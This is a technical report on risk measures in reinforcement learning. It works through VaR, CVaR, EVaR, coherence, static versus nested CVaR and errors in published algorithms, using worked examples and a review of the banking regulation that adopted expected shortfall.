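# Risk-averse reinforcement learning in high-stakes settings: why the correctness of risk measures matters

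## Returns, tails and risk measures

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. It receives a numerical reward after each decision, and the usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible on average. Risk-averse reinforcement learning instead seeks a way of acting that still does tolerably in its worst runs, even if the average reward is lower. One terrible run can outweigh many good ones in autonomous driving, robot collision avoidance, the timing of liver transplants, HIV treatment and the liquidation of investments, all of which Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) list as applications in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*.

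A risk measure defines what "worst runs" means. It is a rule that turns a spread of possible outcomes into one number. The most common choice in this field is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share of outcomes, say the worst tenth. Computing that number correctly is very important. Hau and colleagues show that a popular method for maximising CVaR can return a policy that is not the best one, no matter how finely one runs the computation. They also point to a published "CVaR" that measures something else.

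### Decisions, policies and returns

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the decision maker observes the current state and picks an action. The decision maker then receives a reward, and the system moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) uses the example of when to start antiretroviral therapy for HIV. A patient who waits gives up some immediate benefit to the immune system but avoids later side effects, such as added cardiac risk, and the decision comes up again each period.

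A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on only the current state or on the whole history, and may include randomness. For a planner who cares only about the average return, some policy that depends only on the current state (and on the time left, if the run has a fixed end) and never randomises is optimal. Hau and colleagues note that this guarantee can fail when the objective is risk-averse. Near the end of a run, a gamble can be acceptable to someone who has already collected plenty of reward but too risky for someone close to disaster, so the best action in a given state depends on how the run has gone.

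The return, written $X$ below, is the total reward of one run:

$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t .$$

In tasks with no fixed end, a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that the sum of rewards stays finite. Two runs of the same policy generally give different returns because the environment is random. A policy therefore has a distribution of returns, and every risk measure in this section summarises that distribution. A planner can apply the measure once, to the return of the whole run (static risk), or at every step, to the value of what follows (nested risk).

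### Value at risk

Suppose a delivery company can choose between two routes. Route A pays 100 with probability 0.95 and −400 with probability 0.05. Route B always pays 60. The mean of A is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75, so a planner who maximises the mean takes A.

Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of the worst α share of outcomes, where the risk level α is a number such as 0.1 or 0.05. Formally,

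$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{z : P(X < z) \le \alpha\},$$

the highest threshold that the return falls short of with probability at most α. Its appeal is that people can read it. A physician who maximises the 0.10 quantile of a patient's health gain, to take an example from Li and colleagues, is maximising the gain that the patient will reach with at least 90% probability.

At α = 0.1, the VaR of route A is 100, because the chance of a return below 100 is 0.05 and the chance of falling below any higher threshold exceeds 0.1. The VaR of B is 60, so a planner who maximises VaR also takes A, and by a wider margin than one who maximises the mean. Worse, the size of the loss has no effect on this choice, since the VaR of A would still be 100 if the −400 were −4,000.

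### Three ways to write CVaR

CVaR fixes this by averaging over the whole tail. It is also called expected shortfall or average value at risk, among other names, and there are three standard ways to write it.

The plainest definition of CVaR is the average of the worst α share of returns. Suppose 1,000 runs of route A match the expected proportions exactly, so 50 return −400 and 950 return 100. With α = 0.1, the worst share is 100 runs, the 50 bad ones and 50 of the good ones, and their average is −150. Every run of route B returns 60, so its CVaR is 60, and a planner who maximises CVaR takes B.

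Half of that tail consists of perfectly good runs, and this is where careless definitions go wrong. One might think that CVaR is just the mean of all returns at or below the VaR. On route A every return is at or below 100, so that recipe gives 75, the ordinary mean, and the planner goes back to A. Averaging only the returns strictly below the VaR gives −400, which is too harsh. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give the exact version. With $q$ for the VaR, and the sign turned so that higher is better, it is

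$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big( E\big[X\,\mathbf{1}_{\{X \le q\}}\big] - q\,\big(P(X \le q) - \alpha\big)\Big).$$

The second term removes the surplus when the outcomes at or below $q$ have more probability than α. For route A, the first term is 75 and the surplus is a probability of 0.9 at a value of 100, so the CVaR is (75 − 90)/0.1 = −150. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, a talk abstract, describes how CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at the VaR. A continuous distribution has no such atom, so the naive recipe works. But finite MDPs have discrete returns, so the correction matters more here than it might elsewhere.

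The next way of writing it turns CVaR into a maximisation over a single number:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup_{z}\Big( z - \frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[(z - X)_+\big]\Big).$$

Here $(z-X)_+$ is the shortfall of the return below a target $z$, and is zero if the return meets the target. Raising the target by one unit adds one to the expression, but each unit of expected shortfall subtracts $1/\alpha$. For route A at α = 0.1, any target between −400 and 100 has an expected shortfall of 0.05 × (z + 400), so the expression is 0.5z − 200, which rises with z. Above 100, every run falls short and the expression becomes 750 − 9z, which falls as z rises. The maximum is at z = 100, where the value is 100 − 25/0.1 = −150.

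The best target is the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, built a portfolio method on this property because it lets an investor compute VaR and optimise CVaR together. The property is useful in reinforcement learning because fixing the target leaves an ordinary average.

The last way puts the caution into the probabilities. Let outcome $i$ have value $x_i$ and probability $p_i$. Then

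$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \min_{\xi}\Big\{\sum_i \xi_i x_i \;:\; \sum_i \xi_i = 1,\; 0 \le \xi_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

An imagined opponent can redistribute the probabilities to hurt the planner, but cannot make any outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it was. On route A, the opponent puts as much probability as possible on −400. With α = 0.1, that is ten times 0.05, or 0.5. The other 0.5 goes to 100, so the mean is again −150. On route B, the opponent has nothing to redistribute, so the mean does not change.

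This form also lets us read CVaR as protection against a wrong model. If the company has misjudged the chance of disaster on route A, the mean return is still at least −150 as long as the true chance is no more than 0.5.

The three forms give the same number for any one distribution, but they are not interchangeable as starting points for algorithms. Hau and colleagues trace the failures they found to planners that use the reweighting form to search for a policy, although it is safe only for evaluating a fixed policy.

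For α between 0.05 and 1, the CVaR of route A is 100 − 25/α, so it falls as α decreases. It equals the mean of 75 at α = 1, 60 at α = 0.625 and −400 at α = 0.05, and it stays at −400 for all smaller α. A planner who maximises CVaR therefore takes B for any α below 0.625. Route A's CVaR changes continuously with α, whereas its VaR jumps from −400 to 100 as α rises above 0.05. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is continuous in α for every distribution, so a small change in the risk level never makes the reported risk jump.

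They also prove that CVaR can be estimated from simulated runs of a policy alone. The average of the worst $\lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$ of $n$ sampled returns converges to CVaR with probability 1 as $n$ grows. The corresponding estimate of VaR need not converge. For route A at α = 0.05 with 1,000 runs, the fiftieth-worst return is −400 if at least 50 runs went badly and 100 if fewer than 50 did. The estimate keeps switching between these two values however many runs are added.

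### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. They come from finance, where people usually write them for losses. For rewards, with $\rho$ for the measure and higher values better, they read:

- Monotonicity: if $X$ pays at least as much as $Y$ in every circumstance, then $\rho(X) \ge \rho(Y)$.
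- Translation invariance: a sure extra payment of $c$ raises $\rho$ by exactly $c$.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all rewards by a positive number $h$ multiplies $\rho$ by $h$.
- Subadditivity: the risk of a sum is no greater than the sum of the risks. For rewards the inequality turns round, to $\rho(X+Y) \ge \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$.

VaR satisfies all of these except subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche show the failure with two risky bonds that never default together. If each bond loses 100 with probability 0.06 and otherwise loses nothing, and α = 0.1, then each has a VaR of 0, because its chance of loss is below 10%. Someone who holds both has a 12% chance of losing 100, so the VaR of the pair is −100, which is worse than the sum of the separate VaRs, 0. CVaR gives −60 for each bond and −100 for the pair, which is better than the sum of −120.

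The naive recipe, which takes the mean of all outcomes at or below the VaR, breaks the same rule. It gives −6 for each bond and −100 for the two together. So without the correction term above, the measure is not coherent.

Diversification is relevant to robots and patients as well as banks, because a return is itself a sum of the rewards from successive steps. With a subadditive measure, the risk of the whole run is at most the sum of the risks of its steps. With VaR, a run can have a bad tail even when every step looks safe, as with the pair of bonds.

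### Entropic risk and EVaR

Two other measures turn up often enough to need a definition. The entropic risk measure replaces the tail with an exponential penalty:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\big[e^{-\beta X}\big], \qquad \beta > 0.$$

Low returns make $e^{-\beta X}$ very large, so they dominate the average, especially when β is large. The measure approaches the mean as β shrinks to zero and the worst possible outcome as β grows. The idea goes back to Howard and Matheson's 1972 work on exponential utility.

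It is not coherent, because it fails positive homogeneity, and so a change in the unit of reward can reverse a decision. With β = 0.001, route A scores about 68 and route B 60, so A wins. If the same rewards are expressed in a unit a tenth the size, every figure becomes ten times larger. With β unchanged, route A then scores about −1,125 and route B 600, so B wins. Li and colleagues raise a related objection, that it is hard to know what value to give β before solving the problem.

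Entropic value at risk (EVaR) removes the free parameter by choosing the most favourable β for a given risk level:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup_{\beta > 0}\Big(\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X] + \frac{\log \alpha}{\beta}\Big).$$

Since $\log\alpha$ is negative, the second term lowers the value, most strongly when β is small. EVaR is coherent and, like CVaR, has a reweighting form. Here the opponent can choose any probabilities whose relative entropy from the true ones (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) is at most $-\log\alpha$. There is no separate cap on each outcome's probability, and on route A the opponent can raise the probability of −400 from 0.05 to about 0.89, compared with 0.5 under CVaR. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α.

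| Measure (α = 0.1) | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75 | 60 | A |
| VaR | 100 | 60 | A |
| CVaR | −150 | 60 | B |
| EVaR | about −343 | 60 | B |

### Conventions that change the objective

The literature uses different conventions for almost everything above, and a mistake in converting between them produces a formula that looks right but optimises the wrong objective.

In this report, the risk level α is the share of worst outcomes included in the average, so a smaller α means more caution. Many authors instead use the confidence level, 1 − α, and write 0.95 where this report writes 0.05. If someone enters 0.95 into code that expects a tail share, the code averages the worst 95% of outcomes. For route A that average is about 74, close to the mean, so a planner meant to be cautious takes A.

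Sign conventions also cause trouble. Finance papers mostly treat the random quantity as a loss, so the bad tail is the upper one and the planner minimises. Acerbi and Tasche take profits as input but report the risk as a positive loss, so their figure for route A would be 150 rather than the −150 given here. These differences don't matter if one converts every part of the formulation consistently. Hau and colleagues remark that the various formulations of CVaR lead to identical preferences once the rewards and the risk level match.

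When returns are discrete, the α-quantile may not be unique. Hau and colleagues give the example of a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, for which any number from 0 to 1 is a valid 0.5-quantile. They define VaR as the highest of these values, the upper quantile, while Li and colleagues maximise the lowest. On route A at α exactly 0.05, the upper quantile is 100 and the lower is −400, so a planner that maximises the upper quantile picks A and one that maximises the lower picks B. When a planner divides the allowance α among the possible next states, the total may equal α for the upper quantile but must stay strictly below it for the lower. Hau and colleagues found that the algorithm by Li and colleagues uses the wrong condition. CVaR avoids this ambiguity because, as Acerbi and Tasche show, any quantile in the interval yields the same CVaR.

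The most instructive error involves CVaR. Li and colleagues correctly describe it in words as the expectation over the worst cases, but they take their formula from a definition that Rockafellar and Uryasev gave for losses in their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. At a confidence level τ, the formula is the τ-quantile plus 1/(1 − τ) times the expected excess above that quantile. For losses, this averages the worst outcomes. But Li and colleagues maximise the formula over cumulative reward, where the upper tail contains the best outcomes, so the planner maximises the average of the *best* 1 − τ share of runs.

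At τ = 0.1, the planner ignores the worst tenth of runs and scores route A at 100 and route B at 60. No value of τ makes it cautious enough to choose B, because the average of A's best runs is never below A's mean of 75.

Hau and colleagues identify the quantity as $-\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\alpha}[-X]$ and note that it is not a coherent risk measure. The two bonds confirm this, because the inequality for sums fails for them. At τ = 0.1, each bond alone scores 0, since the best 90% of outcomes contain no default, while the pair scores about −2.2. Because the quantity differs from CVaR, Hau and colleagues did not assess whether the accompanying algorithm computes it correctly.

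## Why high-stakes fields choose CVaR

A planner who maximises the average return will accept a rare disaster if enough other runs improve a little. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous car that shortens its mean travel time by adding a small chance of collision. Planning for the worst possible outcome avoids this, but *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) points out that it would keep the car in the garage, since that is the only way to guarantee it never crashes.

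CVaR lies between the two, and α sets how close it is to each. Other measures also lie between them, so the choice of CVaR needs further argument, and some arguments for it are stronger than others.

### How bad the tail is

A common way to keep a robot safe is a chance constraint, which caps the probability of failure. Majumdar and Pavone note that capping at α the probability of falling below some threshold is the same as requiring VaR at level α to be at least that threshold. A chance constraint therefore has the same weakness as VaR.

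In one example, a planner who maximises VaR at α = 0.3 accepts a 20% chance of losing 10 billion instead of 3 billion to save 0.01 billion in another outcome, while a planner who maximises CVaR rejects that trade.

This argument depends on losses that vary in size. Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions, and if all collisions are equally bad, the planner needs only the probability. CVaR can even be a worse measure than the probability here. Suppose a run returns −L with probability p and 0 otherwise. While p is below α, the CVaR is −Lp/α, so a safer policy gets a better score, but once p reaches α, the CVaR stays at −L. At α = 0.05, route A from the delivery example (a 5% chance of −400) scores −400, and so would a route with a 50% chance of −400.

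So a designer who keeps lowering α to get a safer policy can end up with an objective that no longer rewards safety. To avoid this, the designer has to keep α above the failure rate of the best available policy.

### Axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone approach the choice by asking what properties any sensible measure of risk must have. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that lets a robot operate only after its owner deposits enough money to cover whatever might go wrong, and they treat the size of the deposit as the risk. They argue for six properties, four of which are the coherence properties.

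The other two are comonotone additivity and law invariance. Comonotone additivity means that if two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum is the sum of their risks. The agency therefore gives no discount for a second robot that fails whenever the first one does. Law invariance means that two tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

CVaR has all six properties, but VaR and the entropic risk measure do not, because they are not coherent. The popular mean-variance measure, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, has only translation invariance and law invariance. Majumdar and Pavone show how the lack of monotonicity can lead to a bad choice between two controllers facing four equally likely disturbances. One controller's rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4, and the other's are −2, −2, −3 and −4. The mean minus the variance is −3.75 for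 the first and about −3.44 for the second, so the planner picks the second, even though it is never better and is worse under one disturbance. The second scores higher because its lower best reward reduces the variance by more than it reduces the mean.

The two controllers in this example differ only in their best quarter of outcomes, so they have the same CVaR at every α up to 0.75, even though one is better. The usual criticism of CVaR is that it ignores how good the good outcomes are. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) shows that several policies can share the best possible CVaR, and gives an algorithm that maximises the mean among them. This algorithm would select the right controller here without worsening CVaR.

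Breaking ties doesn't help someone who would give up a little CVaR for a much better mean. That person can maximise a weighted average of the two, which the axioms also allow. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that the measures with all six properties are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different risk levels. These include the mean and the worst case. In the delivery-route example, a planner who mixes the mean with the CVaR at α = 0.1 takes the safe route B if the CVaR's weight is above about 7%. So the axioms are a good reason to reject VaR and mean-variance, but a much weaker reason to choose CVaR alone over a mixture.

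The axioms also fit some tasks better than others. Interpreting risk as a deposit requires costs in money. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity matter for low-level control. They give the example of a humanoid robot whose cost adds its torso tilt to its gaze error. The robot can't do one task without the other, so the sum of the separate risks has no clear meaning.

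For tasks with many steps, Majumdar and Pavone recommend a nested measure rather than the CVaR of the whole run (static CVaR), though they concede that its value is harder to interpret. Muni and colleagues prefer static CVaR partly for that reason, and add that nested measures often lead to overly conservative behaviour.

### A setting that people can read

Most people can picture the average of the worst tenth of runs, but a penalty in the reward is harder to interpret. On the delivery routes, an extra penalty of 300 for each disaster brings route A's mean down to 60, level with route B, and any larger penalty makes the planner choose B. That threshold applies only to this pair of routes, and a designer who tunes penalties until the behaviour looks right is doing what Majumdar and Pavone call "cost function hacking". If someone can justify a specific penalty for a crash, though, the ordinary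 mean with that penalty included is a good objective, and arguably a better one than CVaR.

Expected utility is the general version of this approach. The planner applies a fixed function to the return, usually one that counts losses more heavily than gains, and maximises the function's average value. Majumdar and Pavone object that people's choices violate the theory, since people avoid gambles with unknown probabilities. This objection seems weak, because how people choose doesn't settle how a machine should choose.

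Expected utility also has an advantage over static CVaR, under which the best choice can depend on good outcomes that did not occur. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the delivery customer cancels and pays 1,000 anyway, so the route matters only in the other 10% of cases. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs are those without a cancellation. The CVaR is then 75 for route A and 60 for route B, so the planner intends to take A. If the order stands and the planner recalculates at α = 0.1, the CVaR is −150 for A and 60 for B, so the planner switches to B. Someone who maximises expected utility would not switch, because the cancelled runs add the same amount to both options.

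A fixed penalty on shortfalls can't reproduce CVaR either. With a target of 100, route A falls short by 25 on average and route B by 40, so a planner who penalises the shortfall chooses A, however heavy the penalty. CVaR ranks B higher because its maximisation finds the best target for each route separately.

α is easy to interpret, but that doesn't settle which value to use. Majumdar and Pavone leave the question open and suggest learning a risk measure from the choices people make in the same kind of task. It often helps to find the α at which the decision changes. For the delivery routes this is 0.625, so people who disagree about whether α should be 0.05 or 0.3 can still agree on route B. The algorithm of Muni and colleagues computes policies for all risk levels in a single run, so this check doesn't need a separate run for each level.

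The risk measure should also apply to the total return that the affected person or company ends up with. A company that makes 1,000 independent deliveries expects about 75,000 from route A and gets 60,000 from route B, and the chance that A earns less in total is below one in 10,000. If the company maximised the CVaR of each delivery, it would give up a fifth of its expected income for protection it hardly needs. Rigter describes an aggressive medical treatment that is best for most patients but harms a minority. A patient who is harmed cannot offset that result with other patients' better ones.

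### Protection against a wrong model

As the reweighting form shows, CVaR gives some protection against a wrong model. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, work out what this means for runs with many steps. The imagined opponent now multiplies the probability of each transition at step $t$ by a factor $\delta_t$. The new probabilities must still sum to one, and the product of the factors along any run must not exceed 1/α. Written for rewards, their result is

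$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \min_{\delta}\Big\{ E_{\delta}[X] \;:\; \delta_1\delta_2\cdots\delta_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{on every run}\Big\},$$

where $E_\delta$ is the mean under the changed probabilities. The reason is short. The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, so the product of the factors is the amount by which the opponent has made that run more likely. Capping it at 1/α gives the reweighting form of CVaR, applied to whole runs. A planner who maximises CVaR is therefore maximising the mean return under the worst error of this kind.

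The opponent has to spread the budget over the whole run. At α = 0.1 the budget is 10, and doubling the probability of each of three bad transitions uses a factor of 8, which leaves 1.25 for the rest. Chow and colleagues contrast this with nested risk, where the worst can happen at every step. With nested CVaR at the same α, the opponent gets a new factor of 10 at each step, so a run can become 1,000 times as likely after three steps.

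Chow and colleagues let each factor depend only on the current state and the next one, but exact equality requires an opponent who can also use the history. Take three fair coin flips that each lose 1 on tails, let the state be the latest flip, and set α = 0.5. The worst half of runs have at least two tails and an average return of −2.25. To reach that average, the opponent must force tails on the last flip after heads then tails, but leave it fair after two tails. An opponent who sees only the latest flip can't do both. CVaR is still a safe lower bound against this weaker opponent, and the two become equal if the state also records the rewards so far.

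The same paper also presents a planning algorithm. Hau and colleagues refute the theorems that this algorithm finds an optimal policy, but their counterexample doesn't affect the equivalence, which concerns the value of a given policy.

This protection covers only the mean return. A planner who wants both a good average over the worst tenth of runs and some allowance for a wrong model has to evaluate the model at a lower CVaR level. If the true probability of any run could be up to twice what the model gives, the guaranteed CVaR at 0.1 is the model's CVaR at 0.05. Events missing from the model remain unprotected against, because multiplying a probability of zero by ten still gives zero.

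The cap is also the same for all probabilities, whether they are estimated from a million observations or guessed. Robust planning can be more selective, because the designer lists the models that seem plausible and maximises the mean under the worst of them. Rigter objects that this can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely one. Majumdar and Pavone accept worst-case planning for some low-level tasks, such as keeping a robot on a set trajectory. For a car in traffic, where almost any manoeuvre has some conceivable fatal outcome, CVaR at a moderate α is much easier to defend than worst-case planning.

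### The bank capital rule

The best-known adoption of CVaR is in banking, where it is called expected shortfall. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets global standards for the capital that banks must hold against losses. In 2014, according to Majumdar and Pavone, it replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk (losses on traded assets). They see this as a sign of how influential the coherence axioms have been.

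The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks that use their own models to compute expected shortfall daily at the 97.5th percentile (α = 0.025 in the convention used here). For normally distributed losses, this is about 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as VaR at α = 0.01 (2.33), so switching from VaR to expected shortfall matters mainly when the tail is fatter than normal.

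The committee supplements the risk measure with two other requirements. Banks must calibrate expected shortfall to the most severe twelve months in a record that goes back at least to 2007. They also get only part of the credit for diversification that a coherent measure would give, because the rule takes the simple average of the whole portfolio's expected shortfall and the sum of the expected shortfalls for each class of risk. As a rough illustration, the two bonds from the discussion of coherence have CVaRs of −60 each and −100 together, so the rule would give −110 if each bond were its own class.

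VaR has not disappeared either. Banks still use it to measure the risk that a borrower defaults, at the 99.9th percentile over one year.

Adoption has been slow. The Basel Committee finalised its revised market risk rules in January 2019, with a start date of 1 January 2023, but reports that they were in effect in only about 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025. In March 2026, its oversight body again called for full implementation as soon as possible (Bank for International Settlements, 2026). A US proposal from the same month would replace VaR with expected shortfall because the latter "better accounts for tail risk" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

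The EU planned to apply the rules from 1 January 2027, with three years of relief, including a multiplier to offset capital increases. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* said this would happen only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported on 3 December that the Commission was still working on the final reforms.

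Even where the rules apply, a bank can avoid the expected shortfall calculation by using the regulator's standardised approach instead of its own models. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS did so. Bautzer (2026) found in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the EU's relief has done little to encourage European banks to use internal models.

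The Basel rule offers only limited support for using CVaR in reinforcement learning, because the regulator uses expected shortfall to measure portfolios that people have already built. A learning algorithm searches for policies that score well on the measure, so it tends to exploit errors in the calculation.

### Uses outside banking

Brazil's electricity system already uses CVaR in the objective that schedules its power stations. Evidence from robotics and medicine is mostly at an earlier stage. Hau and colleagues list uses in both fields and in unmanned aircraft, but they cite research papers, and a paper on HIV treatment doesn't mean that any clinic doses patients this way. They also warn that their counterexample affects published work on motion planning for automated vehicles, which used Chow and colleagues' algorithm unchanged. Chow and colleagues tested that algorithm only in simulation,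 planning paths across a grid with thousands of states.

Researchers have also applied CVaR to learning from human feedback, which developers use to fine-tune language models. A person compares pairs of runs, and the program infers a reward from the comparisons. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study what happens when some of the answers are false. In each episode, their program compares one run with a fixed reference run, and an adversary may flip up to $C$ of the $K$ answers. They support their theory with numerical experiments, not with a language model, so this part of the field is also at the simulation stage.

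False answers matter more under CVaR than under the mean because CVaR can weight a run in the tail by as much as 1/α. Suppose false answers make the disaster on route A look like −300 when it is really −400. The mean rises from 75 to 80, but the CVaR rises from −150 to −100 at α = 0.1, and by the full 100 at α = 0.05. A very small α therefore makes the policy depend heavily on the reward estimates for a few runs, which are often the runs that people have compared least.

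Ni and Lai's method gives less weight to comparisons in directions where the reward estimate is still uncertain, since a false answer does most damage there. They prove a bound on the total CVaR lost while learning, relative to the best policy. Apart from factors that don't involve α, its main terms are

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{C}{\alpha}.$$

Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first term, the ordinary loss from learning, by about 3.2 and the second term, the loss from the false answers, by 10. Under four kinds of attack, the weighted method consistently lost less than an unweighted version.

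## Risk of the whole run, risk at each step, and exact optimisation

A planner who wants a good CVaR has to decide what to take the CVaR of. Static CVaR is a property of the total reward of the whole run, so later gains can make up for an early loss. Nested CVaR treats each step as a risk of its own. Working backwards from the end of the run, where $V_T = 0$, the planner computes

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big].$$

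Each value is the average over the worst α share of possible next outcomes, and the future value inside the brackets is itself an average of this kind.

### Two gambles

The two objectives can lead to opposite policies even in a problem with only two decisions. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a player chooses twice between a sure loss of 5 and a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1. The risk level is α = 0.1.

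| Policy | Possible returns | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble twice | 200 (81%), 90 (18%), −20 (1%) | 79 | −20 |
| Gamble once, at a fixed step | 95 (90%), −15 (10%) | −15 | −15 |
| Take −5 twice | −10 (100%) | −10 | −10 |

Someone who gambles twice loses both times in 1% of runs. The worst tenth of runs consists of that 1%, at −20, and another 9% at 90, so the static CVaR is

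$$\frac{0.01 \times (-20) + 0.09 \times 90}{0.1} = 79.$$

In their table, Zhou and colleagues report 7.9, which is the sum before dividing by 0.1. The error does not affect their argument, because gambling twice is the best policy either way.

Under nested CVaR, the planner starts with the last step. The worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are all −10, so its CVaR is −10 and the planner prefers the sure −5. One step earlier, the gamble is worth −10 − 5 = −15 and the sure option −5 − 5 = −10, so the planner takes the sure option again. It therefore loses 10 for certain, whereas gambling twice would gain at least 90 in 99% of runs.

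Nested CVaR values two gambles at −20 because it uses the worst tenth of outcomes at both steps, although the two gambles go wrong together in only one run in a hundred. Static CVaR would also value them at −20 if α were 0.01. The size of the contrast depends partly on α. Static CVaR favours gambling over the sure loss at any α above 0.011, and nested CVaR does so at any α above about 0.105. By this measure, nested CVaR is about ten times as cautious in this game, and the example sets α just below the level at which nested CVaR would favour gambling.

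### Time inconsistency

Suppose the player plans to gamble twice but, before the second gamble, calculates the CVaR of what remains at the same α of 0.1. The gamble has a CVaR of −10 and the sure option −5, so the player takes the sure option. The return is then 95 in 90% of runs and −15 in the other 10%. Its static CVaR is −15, which is worse than never gambling.

A plan is time-inconsistent if the planner's own later calculations lead them to abandon it, as when the delivery company switched routes once its customer had not cancelled.

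*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) studies CVaR as a model of how people and animals plan, and shows where the disagreement comes from. In its example, the first move gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise it leads to a second state, where the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. For an agent planning from the start with α = 0.1, the runs that reach the second state are the entire worst tenth, so only their mean matters, and the agent prefers the gamble, whose mean is 0.7. An agent that applies α = 0.1 afresh in the second state values the gamble at −2 and refuses it.

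To keep to the original plan, the agent has to raise α from 0.1 to 1 on arrival. Such changes in risk level explain a plan well, but Hau and colleagues show that searching for a policy by planning over them (a dual decomposition) can fail.

A policy that is optimal for static CVaR may also need to remember what has happened. Zhou's game shows this if α rises to 0.15. The best policy is then to gamble first, take −5 after a win and gamble again after a loss. Its return is 95 in 90% of runs, 90 in 9% and −20 in 1%, and its CVaR is

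$$\frac{0.01 \times (-20) + 0.09 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 95}{0.15} \approx 84.3.$$

Gambling twice scores 82.7, the best score for any policy that ignores the result of the first gamble. After a win, taking −5 protects the player from dropping to 90. After a loss, taking −5 would guarantee a return of −15. The options at the second step are identical in the two cases, so a policy that depends only on the current state and the time must choose the same way in both.

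### The case for each objective

Nested CVaR has neither problem, because the planner needs only the current state and never has a reason to depart from the plan. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed the general theory in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), which derives dynamic programming equations for a broad class of nested measures, for runs of fixed length and for infinite discounted ones.

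Nested risk also makes sense when the planner cannot control later decisions. If a player knows that someone else will refuse the gamble at the second step, the best first choice at α = 0.1 is to take −5, because the first gamble would give a CVaR of −15 instead of −10.

The drawback is that nested CVaR becomes more cautious with every step. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that each choice in the second state has a 10% chance of leading to a third state, which has a 10% chance of leading to a fourth, which has a 10% chance of yielding −5. The probability of that outcome from the start is one in 10,000. Nested CVaR at α = 0.1 still carries the −5 back through every stage, so the agent prefers a certain loss of 4 on the first move.

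Gagne and Dayan also simulated an agent on a grid above a lava pit. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling in. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often as the others. At α = 0.18, the nested agent heads for the left exit from the start. An agent that recalculates static CVaR at every state sets out for the right exit but turns back if it slips. The agent that keeps to its original static plan heads for the right exit from every state, even in the bottom row, where an agent starting with the same α would head left. At much higher or lower α, the three behave more alike. Gagne and Dayan computed the static plan with Chow and colleagues' dual decomposition, so it may not be optimal, but the pattern matches the examples one can work out by hand.

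The bottom row is the most uncomfortable case for static CVaR. The agent carries on because runs that reach that row are already in the tail of the original plan, and a bold move there improves the tail's average. The person responsible for the robot at that moment might well want it to stop. Still, if the same person or company bears the total result, static CVaR measures what they care about, and a machine can keep to a plan more easily than a person can. Nested risk is easier to defend when every step has to be survivable on its own. But if a loss at the first step would end the run, the model should include that, and static CVaR will then account for it.

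Nested CVaR is also harder to estimate. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, note that its error bounds grow by a factor of 1/α per remaining step. At α = 0.1 and ten steps, that is a factor of ten billion, which makes the bound useless, though the actual error may be far smaller. Their planner, for robots that cannot observe their state directly, instead applies CVaR to each immediate cost, over the states the robot might be in, and averages over the future as usual. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, use the CVaR of one period's cost once a system has settled into its long-run behaviour. Neither objective measures the tail of the total cost, and the second gives the same score whether the bad periods are scattered or consecutive.

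### The threshold method

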